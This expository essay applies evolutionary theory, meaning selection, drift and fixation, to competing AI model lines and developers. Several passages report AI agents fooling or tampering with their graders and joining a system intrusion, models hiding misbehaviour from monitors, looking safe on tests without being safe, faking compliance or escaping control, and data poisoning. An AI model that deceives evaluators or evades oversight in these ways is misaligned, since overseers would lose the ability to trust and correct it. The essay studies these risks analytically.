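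Heredity is the weakest part of the analogy for safety. A new model may inherit its predecessor's weights, but the developer can redo the safety training for every release, so a lapse in one model need not carry over to the next. The developer's practices, such as how long it tests a model before release, may last much longer. The company is therefore a better candidate than the model for the carrier of some safety traits.

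Dalla Riva thinks the evolutionary assumptions fit small laboratory populations better than commercial markets. They fail if a model's fitness depends heavily on which rivals are around, if the tasks change quickly, or if engineers change their goals. One laboratory test used a population of tiny language models trained on computer code, and the heritable trait was the share of the training code that kept its brackets. Models that predicted correctly bracketed code better than scrambled code left more successors. Over 25 generations, the average share rose from 0.47 to 0.89. Selection among whole models can evidently work, but it neither favors nor disfavors a trait that no test, customer or developer responds to.

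### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects selection to favour less safe AI models. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition between companies and between armies weakens safety measures, and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. An AI is selfish in this sense if it spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. Natural selection requires only variation, some resemblance between one generation and the next, and differences in how fast variants spread, and Hendrycks argues that AI models will meet all three conditions.

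Hendrycks gives the example of two companies, one of which tells its AI never to break the law, while the other tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can, and sometimes something more profitable. Suppose that each earns 100 per task, and that in one task in twenty, breaking a rule would bring in another 100. If nobody ever notices, the second AI earns 105 on average, an advantage of 5%. If a tenth of its violations are noticed, and each of those costs it 1,000, the advantage disappears. If a fifth are noticed, it earns 95 on average, a disadvantage of 5%.

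The same trait can therefore be favoured, neutral or disfavoured, depending on the rate of detection. Hendrycks expects detection to get worse as companies remove human oversight to save money and more capable AIs learn to deceive the people who remain. Even if some developers built well-behaved AIs, others would build less scrupulous ones that outcompete them. He accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent this by ending the competition.

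If the argument holds, a less safe line of models needs less luck to take over. By the formula from the second section, a single copy with a 5% advantage takes over a population of 100 about 4.8% of the time, compared with 1% for a neutral copy. Most such copies still die out, but developers who kept producing them would not have to wait long for one to take over.

### Breeding or the wild

In *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to Hendrycks, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich doubt that competition among AI developers resembles competition in the wild. Boudry suggested in a talk, *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, that people may shape AIs to be friendly and obedient, as they have done with dogs through breeding. According to an essay published by Human Progress, an animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction. Dog breeders compete to please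 owners, who rarely want a dog that bites. On this view, even a fierce race between AI companies would mostly reward models that their customers like.

The reply is convincing for traits that hurt the customer, but less so for traits that hurt others. The Human Progress essay itself mentions that breeders selected pit bulls for aggression against other animals. An army that wants a model to deceive its enemies, or a company that wants one to mislead its competitors' customers, can select for that trait while keeping full control over reproduction. Breeders can also select only for or against traits they notice, and a model's faults may be much harder to see than a dog's.

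*Evolvable AI*, a paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 20 April 2026, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria for fitness and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research said in a statement that the matter is urgent because evolving AI could pass on traits it acquires during its existence and improve itself by design, without waiting for lucky mutations. The three researchers want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under centralised human control.

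A month later, Quillette published *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), which agreed that worries about AI rarely take evolution seriously enough but considered the dangerous scenario further off than the three researchers did. Boudry also condensed his objections into a commentary for PNAS, as he recounts in *What Does AI Want?*. The commentary, *Domesticated, not feral: Why evolvable AI is not yet a Darwinian threat*, appeared on 2 July. *Is evolvable AI a threat?*, on the blog prior probability, compares the two papers and leaves the question open.

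Stuff reports that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry accept that breeder-like control would make a catastrophe less likely, and Boudry and Friederich accept that superintelligent AIs reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger. The two sides disagree about how close we are to losing control.

Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in an intrusion into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Breaking into a company's computers falls far short of living and multiplying there, so the incident does not settle the dispute in favour of the ecosystem scenario, but it weakens any argument that depends on human control being secure.

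The exchange leaves the direction of selection partly open, because it depends on the scenario. In an open ecosystem, an AI that resists shutdown or copies itself has an obvious advantage. Under breeding, developers and customers would normally get rid of such an AI once they noticed. Whether selection favors less obvious faults depends on what their tests reward.

### Harmful traits that score well

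*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates a population of AI models in which those that score higher on a test leave more successors. Each model holds a set of "beliefs", meaning pieces of information that shape its behaviour. Every belief has one number for how well it does on the test and another for how much good or harm it would do in the world. Harm does not itself affect how many successors a model leaves.

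If a belief's score and value are unrelated, a quarter of all beliefs at the start are harmful but score well. By the end of the simulation, their share averaged 35% over 50 runs. If score and value always agree, there are no such beliefs at the start or the end. As the correlation between score and value rises from 0 to 1, the starting share falls only gradually, and it is still about 10% at a correlation of 0.8. Selection removes beliefs that score badly, whether or not they are harmful, so harmful beliefs that score well make up a larger share of those that remain.

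In another of Eicher's results, part of the increase in harmful beliefs comes from how they were counted. In a version with separate clusters of benign, neutral and deceptive beliefs, 10% of beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, and 32% of the final beliefs were harmful and scored well. The 10% leaves out harmful beliefs from the benign and neutral clusters, while the 32% includes them.

When models could mutate, selection also became better at raising test scores without raising the models' true value. Under strong selection, mutation raised the average score from 0.70 to 0.96. With mutation, stronger selection raised scores but slightly lowered true value, from −0.058 to −0.083. Eicher then tried two ways to improve the test. Changing the questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value when used alone. Steadily improving the evaluator's ability to tell good beliefs from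 bad ones reduced deceptive beliefs but also lowered scores. Only combining both measures with mutation reduced deception and raised true value without lowering scores.

The simulation assumes that tests matter and harm doesn't, so it can't show whether real customers would notice the harm. But it does include a type of trait missing from the breeding analogy. Selection directly favours a habit that makes a model look good to its evaluators, even if the habit does harm everywhere else, whereas a hitchhiking variant spreads through its link to a favoured one.

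### Racing a reckless rival

Safety can also slow a developer down. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as heads of rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved their company one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The company that got further won 100 points, or each got 50 if they tied.

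A winner could also lose everything it had earned. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The loser did not face this risk. The next table gives the average earnings, in points, under these rules for players who make the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe, each earns | Unsafe player against a Safe one | Safe player against an Unsafe one | Both Unsafe, each earns |
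|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5.4 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5.4 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At a risk of 10%, Unsafe earns more than Safe whatever the rival does. At 60% or 90%, it earns less than Safe against a rival who always plays Safe. But even at 90%, a player who chooses Unsafe earns more than a rival who chooses Safe, because the Safe player always loses the race. Selection depends on relative success, so if companies with higher earnings expanded at their rivals' expense, the unsafe company in such a pair would grow even though it would have earned much more by playing Safe.

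Fernández Domingos and Han analysed the choices of 338 people in 172 pairs. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their taste for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group later. Its difference from each of the other two was just significant (p = 0.049 for both) but disappeared once they allowed for the players' backgrounds.

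The researchers also found that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so, which suggests that unsafe choices spread by imitation or self-defence. The analysis they had planned in advance gave a smaller effect that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker still. Among pairs that had both just played Safe, players who were further behind were more likely to turn Unsafe, but this was significant only if the analysis included each player's first choice (p = 0.048, otherwise 0.11). In a simpler analysis that averaged over all situations, players who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

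The experiment shows how people respond when cutting corners is faster. Its rules built in that advantage, so it can't show that cutting corners makes real AI development faster, or by how much. It also confined the risk to the winning company, whereas an accident at one AI developer could hurt the others or the public. The players were members of the public with at most a few pounds at stake and no shareholders or regulators to answer to.

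### Quiet years and bad years

In the experiment, an unsafe company faced the consequences of its choices at the end of the race. Lo and Zhao study a similar trade-off over many generations. In their model, a lineage devotes a share of its copies, called the aligned share, to helping people and the rest only to making more copies. Helping uses a fraction c of the resources that would otherwise go to making new copies. Each generation also has a probability p of a shock, such as a failure in the weights or infrastructure that all copies of a lineage share. If lineages cannot repair themselves, only the copies that people restore survive, and people prefer to restore those that helped them.

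Suppose that helping reduces reproduction by 10%, that a shock comes once in 20 generations on average, that people always restore the right copies, and that all lineages start at the same size. A lineage that never helps dies out at the first shock. After 19 quiet generations, a lineage that helps half the time is 2.8 times as large as one that always helps, and the shock then halves this ratio to 1.4. A lineage that helps only a quarter of the time grows even faster in the quiet generations, but it loses so much in the shock that it ends up 18% smaller than the lineage that helps half the time.

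If a is the accuracy with which people restore the right copies, the aligned share that selection favours in such a case is

p/c − (1 − p) × (1 − a)/(2a − 1),

or zero if this is negative. With the same cost and frequency of shocks, the favoured share is 50% at perfect accuracy, 38% if people restore the right copies 90% of the time, and 18% if they do so 80% of the time. Below about 74%, selection favours no help at all. Helping people in general does not protect a lineage, because its rivals profit from a richer or healthier population just as much. It gains an advantage only if people reward it in particular.

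Less aligned lineages gain ground as long as nothing goes wrong. If helping lowers a lineage's fitness by 5% per generation and brings no reward, a fully aligned lineage shrinks to about 8% of its original size, relative to a rival that never helps, over 50 generations without a shock. Those 50 generations take between 12 and 50 years if each lasts three months to a year. If shocks come once in 20 generations, the average wait is between five and 20 years, which is longer than most companies have been selling large language models. An observer during the wait would see aligned lineages losing ground, and could not tell from that alone whether they would win in the long run.

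Copies of one model share weights, so they may all behave alike, and a lineage may be unable to help only half the time. Lo and Zhao calculate that selection then favours either full alignment or none. In the example above, with perfect accuracy, selection favours full alignment only if the lineage's ability to restore itself is less than about 16% of what people can provide. If copies behave independently, some alignment survives until that figure reaches about 53%.

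Rewards in normal times can offset the disadvantage of being helpful. If people reward helpful copies 90% of the time and unhelpful ones 10% of the time, a reward worth 12.5% of a copy's normal output exactly cancels a 10% disadvantage from helping. Selection then favours full alignment however rare shocks are, and with a slightly larger reward it would do so even without shocks. Commercial models earn their developers money largely by being useful, so Lo and Zhao's starting assumption that helping is a disadvantage may be wrong for much of what models do. The assumption is more plausible for help that benefits the public but not the paying customer.

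Punishment works less well than rewards because evaluators make mistakes. Lo and Zhao consider lineages that can comply, ignore the rules, fake compliance or escape from control. If compliance reduces growth by 10%, faking by 15% and escape by 20%, and evaluators have a 10% error rate, selection favours honest compliance only when the penalty reduces growth by between 12% and 56%. Selection favours ignoring the rules if the penalty is weaker, and faking if it is much stronger, because honest lineages then lose so much through false accusations. Lo and Zhao point to a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, and strong training led the models to hide it.

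Nobody knows the real values of these quantities. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 sets of values from ranges they call illustrative, without rewards or self-repair, and selection favoured some alignment in only 8% of them. They stress that the 8% is not a real-world probability. They had no record of past shocks from which to estimate p, and it is equally hard to measure how accurately customers, investors and regulators punish the right developer.

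### Which traits pay and which cost

The answer therefore depends on the trait, which a single label such as "less safe" hides. The table gives the most plausible direction of selection on six kinds of trait when people control which models developers copy.

| Trait | Likely effect on fitness | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that hurt the model's own users and that they notice | Disfavoured | Users who cannot easily switch to a rival |
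| Open resistance to shutdown or correction | Disfavoured | Reproduction outside human control |
| Harm to outsiders that profits the user | Favoured | Detection and penalties large enough to cancel the profit |
| Looking safe on tests without being safe | Favoured | Evaluators who improve as fast as the models |
| Skipping slow or costly precautions | Favoured in quiet years, disfavoured after an accident | Customers who pay for precautions, or who forget accidents |
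| Hidden flaws that neither tests nor users respond to | Close to neutral | An accident or a new test that exposes them |

The first two rows rest mostly on the analogy with breeding, and nobody in this debate has measured how many customers a developer loses after a safety failure. The third and fourth rows have better support, but it comes from arguments and simulations rather than market data. If those arguments and simulations are right, the traits in these two rows will tend to spread through selection, and drift would be the wrong explanation.

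Chance can matter most for the traits in the last row. A developer might choose a base model for its speed or price and carry over a flaw that nobody had looked for. Whether the flaw spread would then depend on what other strengths its carriers happened to have. Skipping precautions is a harder case, because it may be slightly disadvantageous on average but show no disadvantage for years at a time. Such a trait resembles the variants from the third section whose fitness changes for all carriers at once, which can take over even large populations. Even a trait in the first row can spread by luck if its disadvantage is slight and only a few lineages compete.

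## When do populations of AI models follow chance rather than selection?

Researchers have measured drift in two kinds of AI population. One is a group of agents, which are copies of a language model that respond to one another, each with its own short memory. The other is the set of training examples that an older model produced and a newer model learns from. Nobody has yet recorded one commercial line of AI models replacing another by chance.

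### Agents that have to agree on a name

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play a *naming game*. At each step, two random agents each picked a name from a list of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent's instructions included its last five games but did not mention that it belonged to a group. The population is the 24 agents, the variants are the letters, and a letter reaches fixation when every agent uses it.

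With all four models the researchers tried, groups settled on a single letter, usually within about 15 rounds. The winner varied from run to run, but some letters won much more often than others. Chance alone would have made each letter win about equally often. For two of the models, single agents with no memory had shown no significant preference among the ten letters, so the bias apparently arose while the agents were interacting.

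The researchers traced such a bias in Meta's Llama 3.1, using only the letters Q and M. On their first pick, agents chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from half. Agents almost always kept their letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. By the third pick, 56% chose M, because the model responded differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M picked M next 85% of the time. An agent that had played Q against M and then M against Q picked Q next only 45% of the time.

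M therefore had a selective advantage that appeared only once agents had something to remember, so anyone testing single agents would have classed the two letters as neutral. The advantage was large enough to undo fixation. Llama 3.1 groups that started with every agent using the weaker letter switched to the stronger one without any outside push. Other groups switched only after the researchers added agents that always used the rival letter. The share of these agents needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter.

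### Larger groups leave less to luck

A group of 24 is small enough for chance to affect the outcome. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, varied the size of the group and gave agents only two words to choose from. To avoid running thousands of agents directly, they recorded how likely each of four models was to pick either word after each of the 1,365 possible memories, then used these probabilities to simulate agents. The simulations agreed closely with direct runs of the models.

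In one case, OpenAI's GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between the words "White" and "African". Across the four group sizes shown, from smallest to largest, 63%, 72%, 98% and 100% of runs ended with everyone using "African". The size at which the winner became certain ranged from two agents, for one pair of words with Llama, to about 10,000, for another pair with Qwen.

The fixation formulas predict this pattern for a small, constant advantage, but the word's advantage was probably not constant. In the Moran process, the weaker variant takes as long to win, on average, as the stronger one, but in the larger naming games, groups took longer to settle on the weaker word than on the stronger one. Flint and colleagues calculated that, for some pairs of words, a very large group could stay on either word once everybody used it. For those pairs, selection favours whichever word is far enough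 ahead, so chance matters mainly at the start.

### How an arbitrary choice snowballs

In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) built a model of such games that is simple enough to solve. Each agent has a probability of using each label. At every step, a random speaker picks a label according to its probabilities, and a random listener shifts its own probabilities a fraction α of the way towards that label.

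Suppose there are two labels, "Dog" and "Cat", every agent starts at 50%, and α is 0.2. If the first speaker picks "Dog", the listener's probability of using "Dog" rises to 60%, so the listener is more likely to say "Dog" when it later speaks. Tanaka calls this process *memetic drift*. Chance plays a role because each speaker transmits a single word sampled from its probabilities. If speakers could transmit their full probabilities, every agent would stay at 50%.

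Now suppose that speakers lean slightly towards one label. From an even start, the chance that the favoured label wins is approximately

1/(1 + e^−Γ), where Γ = m × N × h / α.

N is the number of agents, m is the number of labels a speaker sends at a time, and α is the fraction by which listeners adjust. The bias h multiplies a speaker's odds of picking the favoured label by e^h, so h = 0.02 turns odds of 1 to 1 into 1.02 to 1. The bias matters more in larger groups and with longer messages, because both average out the luck of single picks. It matters less when listeners learn faster, because each lucky pick then moves them further.

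The table uses h = 0.02, α = 0.2 and one label at a time.

| Agents | Γ | Favoured label wins | Other label wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8 | 69% | 31% |
| 24 | 2.4 | 92% | 8% |
| 100 | 10 | 99.995% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 800 | 80 | practically always | practically never |

The formula is Kimura's for a variant that starts with half of the population. For any starting share p, Tanaka's model gives the favoured label a chance of

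(1 − e^(−2Γp)) / (1 − e^(−2Γ)),

which has 2Γ where Kimura's formula has 4Ns. When p is 1/2, the numerator is 1 − e^−Γ. The denominator is a difference of two squares, (1 − e^−Γ) × (1 + e^−Γ), so the common factor cancels and leaves 1/(1 + e^−Γ).

A disfavoured label's chance of winning depends heavily on its starting share. Among 24 agents, it wins 8% of the time from an even start. If it started with a share of 1/24, like a single new mutant, it would win only about 0.2% of the time, compared with 4.2% for a neutral label. Naming games begin with no established label, so a worse label has a far better chance than it would if it had to displace one.

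The formula also assumes that the agents are similar to one another and still uncertain. If listeners copied what they received (α = 1), each would soon use one label with certainty. A bias that multiplies a label's odds by e^h would then have no effect, whatever the value of Γ.

### Tests with GPT-4o and Claude

Tanaka had GPT-4o agents choose between "Dog" and "Cat" as the name for one fixed thing. In groups of eight, the winner varied from run to run. In groups of 800, a weak bias was enough for "Cat" to win consistently.

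To measure drift alone, Tanaka used three made-up labels, such as "hdsad", that no model should prefer. The agents were copies of either GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, in groups of N = 2 to 32. Tanaka measured agreement as the sum of the squared label shares, which is 1/3 for an even split and 1 for unanimity. Early in a run, one interaction raised this sum by an amount roughly proportional to 1/N². One pick changes one listener out of N, so it shifts the group's average by an amount proportional to 1/N, and squaring the shares turns this into 1/N².

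The number of interactions before the group agreed grew roughly as N², as it does for a neutral variant in the Moran process. A group four times as large needs about 16 times as many interactions, or four times as many per agent. Both models followed these patterns, but with only five runs for each group size. Tanaka stopped each run after 30 interactions per agent and timed only the runs that had reached agreement by then. This excludes slow runs, which should be more common in large groups, so the true growth may be steeper. In another test, GPT-4o speakers in groups of four sent m labels at a time, with m from one to four, and early drift fell roughly as 1/m.

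A large group reliably follows its model's bias, but that bias may favor a wrong answer. Copies of one model tend to err on the same problems. Ferreira (2026), in *Cognitive Cells*, tested a small model on arithmetic problems and found a correlation of about 0.63 between the errors of different copies. By a formula from survey statistics, N such copies count as N/(1 + (N − 1) × 0.63) independent voters, which never exceeds about 1.6. Real votes did somewhat better because the copies' wrong answers often differed. Ferreira also proposes mapping where drift gives way to selection in groups of small models, but has not yet done it.

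### Training examples as the population

Drift can also affect what a model can do if the model learns from an earlier model's output. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, represents a model's knowledge as a list of items, such as facts or skills, each with a probability. The next model's probabilities are the item frequencies in n samples drawn from its parent. This is exactly the Wright–Fisher process, with the n training samples as the individuals, even though each generation has only one model. An item reaches fixation when the model produces nothing else.

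Gilestro measures diversity as the chance that two random samples from a model differ. If each generation has n samples, diversity falls on average by a fraction 1/n per generation. With 200 samples, 37% of the original diversity remains after 200 generations. Machine-learning researchers call the decline of models trained on model output *model collapse*, and drift explains part of it. As with Muller's ratchet, the losses are permanent unless something reintroduces the lost items.

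Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, independently found the same process in text. If a model rewrites an entire collection of texts in each generation, a neutral word's chance of eventually taking over equals its current share of the collection, as for any neutral variant. If the model instead rewrites a random quarter of the collection, drift is less than half as strong per generation, but the word's chance of taking over is the same.

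Riis tried this on the writings of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin, using very simple models that predict each word from the two before it. When the models rewrote all of the text in each generation, 41% to 47% of the original vocabulary remained after 12 generations. When they rewrote only a quarter of it each time, 83% to 86% remained. Modern language models work differently, so these percentages don't apply to them.

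Drift removes rare variants, wanted or unwanted. When Riis planted unusual spellings in the Austen text, they became rarer over the generations, but so did rare correct words. By the same reasoning, a rare harmful habit that nothing favours is much more likely to vanish from a line of models than to take it over. Editors, rankings and automatic checks also affect which text later models learn from, which Riis treats as selection. In Riis's model, checks that reward quality, correctness or novelty preserve structure that unfiltered copying would erase.

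### From thirty kinds of digit to one

Gilestro also ran the process with real neural networks. One of them generated images of 30 kinds of handwritten digits (ten digits, each in three stroke thicknesses), some of them rare. Each new copy of the network was trained only on images generated by the previous copy, and within 15 generations only one kind remained. When about 10% of the training images in each generation were real, all 30 kinds survived.

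Drift alone can hardly explain such a fast collapse. If each generation had learned from 1,000 drawings, drift would have removed only about 1.5% of the diversity in 15 generations. Gilestro compared the network with the exact Wright–Fisher process and found that the network *sharpens*, meaning that it gives the most common kinds an even larger share than they had in its training set. This amounts to selection in favour of whatever is already common. Unless each generation learned from very few drawings, this bias probably caused most of the loss of diversity.

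Two networks that generated sequences departed from the theory in the opposite direction, collapsing more slowly than drift predicts. They *smooth*, giving some probability to items they have never seen, which works like mutation. This slowed the collapse, but the networks also kept producing items that were not in the real data. Counting the surviving items understated the damage, because a network can keep every item and still produce them in the wrong proportions. Gilestro reproduced both kinds of departure by adding one adjustable setting to the copying step.

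### Real data as immigration

Real examples help a line of models keep its diversity, as migrants do for an isolated animal population. Suppose that each generation learns from n samples of its parent's output and k real ones, with k much smaller than n. Gilestro shows that diversity then settles at about 2k/(2k + 1) of the diversity in the real data. This fraction does not depend on n, because a larger n weakens drift but also dilutes the real samples, and the two effects cancel.

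| Samples from the parent | Real samples | Real share | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.5% | 67% |
| 200 | 10 | 4.8% | 95% |
| 200,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 95% |
| 200,000 | 1,000 | 0.5% | 99.95% |

The first and last rows have the same share of real data but very different outcomes. Conservationists have a similar rule of thumb of one migrant per generation, however large the population is. Trained networks need more real data than the formula predicts. The image network needed about 10% real data, while the exact process with 200 samples needed 5%, because real copies also had to make up for the network's sharpening.

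Diversity in this sense depends mostly on common items, so a line of models can keep 95% of it and still lose nearly all the rare items. If an item makes up one in 10,000 real samples, 10,000 real samples per generation have only a 63% chance of including it. Choosing the samples well helps. In Gilestro's simulation of 1,000 items in ten topics, real data aimed at one topic preserved about half of that topic's rare items, while the same amount spread over all topics preserved 7%.

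The number of documents matters for unwanted material too. Gilestro cites an experiment in which about 250 planted documents were enough to teach a rare behaviour to models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest models were trained on about twenty times as much other text as the smallest.

### Populations without rival developers

None of these experiments measures competition between developers. In the naming games, all the agents in a group are copies of the same model, and reaching agreement changes their memories but not the model's weights. A winning label doesn't lead anyone to build more models like the one that used it. The retraining experiments follow a single line of descent, so they can show which abilities a line loses but not which of several lines survives. In competition between developers, the population is the developers themselves, so it could be as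 small as five even if one of them runs 800 agents and trains on a billion examples.

Gilestro came closest to such a competition with three lineages of a small language model, which learned a new skill in each of six generations. In one version, a copy of the highest-scoring lineage replaced the lowest-scoring one after every generation. This raised average scores early on but made little difference by the end. Because the rule always removed the lowest scorer, the experiment could not show how often a worse lineage would survive by luck.

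The labels also had no bearing on safety, since it doesn't matter to anybody whether a group of agents settles on "Dog" or "Cat". Some of the word pairs that Flint and colleagues used are socially sensitive, but the points depended only on whether the two agents matched.

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions that people care about, such as renewable energy against fossil fuels. At each step, one agent received the opinions of all the others and chose its own, based on the model's bias and a pull towards the majority. For example, an agent might choose its preferred opinion 69% of the time in an evenly divided group. With a fairly strong pull, their equation gives the same agent only a 6% chance of choosing it when 95% of the group holds the opposite view, so the group keeps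 that view.

For more than 60% of the opinion pairs, groups of Google's Gemma 3 model could become stuck in this way on the opinion that the model disfavoured. De Marzo and colleagues call this misalignment, although the disfavoured opinion need not be the more harmful one. The groups did not get there by chance, because the researchers set the starting majority themselves. In the case they describe in most detail, groups of 50 that started evenly divided consistently moved to the opinion that the model preferred.

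## Could a less safe line of AI models prevail by chance among a few developers?

Luck matters more when fewer lineages compete, so we first need to count them. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since March 2023, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have held the top score. In data from 1 September 2026, Moonshot, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta also had a model within about seven points of the best one. The top score has been rising by 14 points a year, so all eight companies were within about half a year of the lead. Z.ai and Thinking Machines were within a year of it.

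Commentators put the number lower but disagree about which companies are still in the race. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) argues that three companies dominated until recently, and that Anthropic's stock-market listing has narrowed the race to Anthropic and Google. Eight days earlier, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, had also called it a two-horse race, but between Anthropic and OpenAI, whose best models both scored 174 on the index. Most reasonable counts fall between three and eight lineages.

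### Why running copies do not count

Each of these companies runs its models in very large numbers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer can spread the cost of training one system over millions of instances. Luck averages out only over individuals whose fates are independent, and copies of one model share the same fate. Running millions of copies therefore doesn't raise N into the millions, where luck would have almost no role.

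N is the number of model lineages that can succeed or fail separately, because a single decision can stop every copy of a model. In June 2026, Willison (2026) had a script sending a greeting once a minute to Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable generally available model. One greeting got a reply, and the next got an error message recommending an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 for all users because the US government had barred foreign nationals from using it. Every copy also stops when a developer retires a model.

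Two products can also belong to one lineage. Anthropic released Fable 5 together with Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and expected the two to be about equally well aligned. Any hidden flaw in the underlying model would be present in both products.

### Losing the lead and losing the line

Models often lose the top position. According to Epoch AI, 17 models took the lead between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. Many of them replaced a model from the same company. In the September data, the lead passed from one company to another nine times, and Globaia, which uses the same index, counts twelve by the time the top score reached 174. Some of these changes are within the margin of error. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led Fable 5 by 0.3 points in Epoch AI's earlier analysis, but Fable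 5 led by 0.8 points in the September data.

We can learn little about drift from these changes in the lead, because a company that falls behind usually carries on with its own models. In the September data, OpenAI lost the lead to a rival five times, and the first four times it regained the lead after 16 to 84 days. In the Moran process, by contrast, one line ends and a copy of another replaces it. The nearest equivalent in AI is a company that gives up its own line and builds on another company's. Pejic's description of Microsoft and Amazon comes close, since both work heavily with other companies' models. Such cases are far rarer than changes in the lead.

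### The chances with three, five or eight lines

The figures below are illustrations, because nobody knows how large a less safe line's disadvantage is, or whether it has one. Suppose it does, and the industry works like the street of shops. Now and then a place opens up, and whoever fills it copies one of the existing lines. A 10% disadvantage means that newcomers are nine tenths as likely to copy the less safe line as any other. The table gives the chance that a single less safe line eventually takes over the industry, calculated with the exact formula from the second section.

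| Competing lines | No disadvantage | 10% disadvantage | 50% disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 30% | 14% |
| 5 | 20% | 16% | 3% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 8% | 0.4% |

A 10% disadvantage hardly matters with three lines. With eight, it lowers the less safe line's chance of taking over by only about a third, compared with its chance if nobody cared about safety. A 50% disadvantage makes a takeover unlikely once there are five or more lines. If two of five lines are less safe and each has a 10% disadvantage, the industry has a 34% chance of ending up less safe, against 40% if they had no disadvantage.

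The result doesn't depend much on the order of events. If all five companies release new models at the same time, and each independently chooses which existing line to build on, the chance that a single line with a 10% disadvantage prevails is 13% instead of 16%. This is the Wright–Fisher process, in which drift is weaker.

Small faults probably bring small disadvantages. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, study a lineage whose copies choose between two actions, only one of which succeeds in any generation. The lineage grows fastest if it uses each action as often as that action succeeds. Suppose the first action succeeds 80% of the time. A lineage that chooses it 70% of the time grows about 2.5% more slowly per generation than the best lineage. One that chooses it 75% of the time grows only 0.7% more slowly, so halving the error cuts the disadvantage to about a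 quarter. Among five lines, a disadvantage of 2.5% lowers a line's chance of displacing the others only from 20% to 19%, so a line that is nearly right about what people reward is effectively neutral in such a small population.

Less safe lines can also appear more than once. If four appear one after another, each among four safer lines and with a 10% disadvantage, the chance that at least one takes over is about 50%. With a 50% disadvantage, about 21 would have to appear for the same chance.

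If the process ran long enough, the industry would keep switching between the safer and less safe states. With five lines, a 10% disadvantage and mutations equally common in both directions, it would be in the less safe state about 40% of the time. If less safe variants arose three times as often as safer ones, that would rise to 66%. These are long-run averages that would take many takeovers to reach, so they are useless as a forecast for the next few years. They are more useful for comparing ways of lowering the risk.

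### The same luck protects safe lines

A less safe line may instead have an advantage, as Hendrycks expects. If developers are 10% more likely to build on it than on any other, its chance of taking over among five lines is 24%, compared with 20% if it were neutral. Selection is about as weak when it favours the less safe line as when it works against it. A company that accepts a 10% disadvantage for the sake of safety therefore keeps most of its line's chance of taking over in an industry of five, but would have almost no chance in an industry of 100.

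This makes it hard to say whether more competitors would help. In the next table, one fifth of the lines are less safe in every row, and only the size of the industry changes. Without selection, the less safe lines would win 20% of the time in every row.

| Competing lines | Less safe lines among them | Less safe lines win, if they have a 10% disadvantage | Less safe lines win, if they have a 10% advantage |
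|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 16% | 24% |
| 10 | 2 | 13% | 28% |
| 20 | 4 | 7% | 37% |
| 50 | 10 | 1% | 62% |

With more competitors, the outcome follows selection more closely. This makes safer models more likely to prevail if selection favours safety, and less likely if it doesn't. For someone unsure whether selection favours safety, drift alone is no reason to prefer a larger or smaller industry.

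Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) objected to Hendrycks that people will favour the AIs they like, and asked for a formal model in which people reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days. The calculation above is a very crude model of that kind. It suggests that people's preferences have to be strong as well as pointed in the right direction. Among five lines, a 10% preference for the pleasing ones leaves a displeasing line with four fifths of the chance it would have by luck alone. A preference strong enough to halve its appeal leaves it with about a sixth of that chance.

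### Do companies behave like shops on a street?

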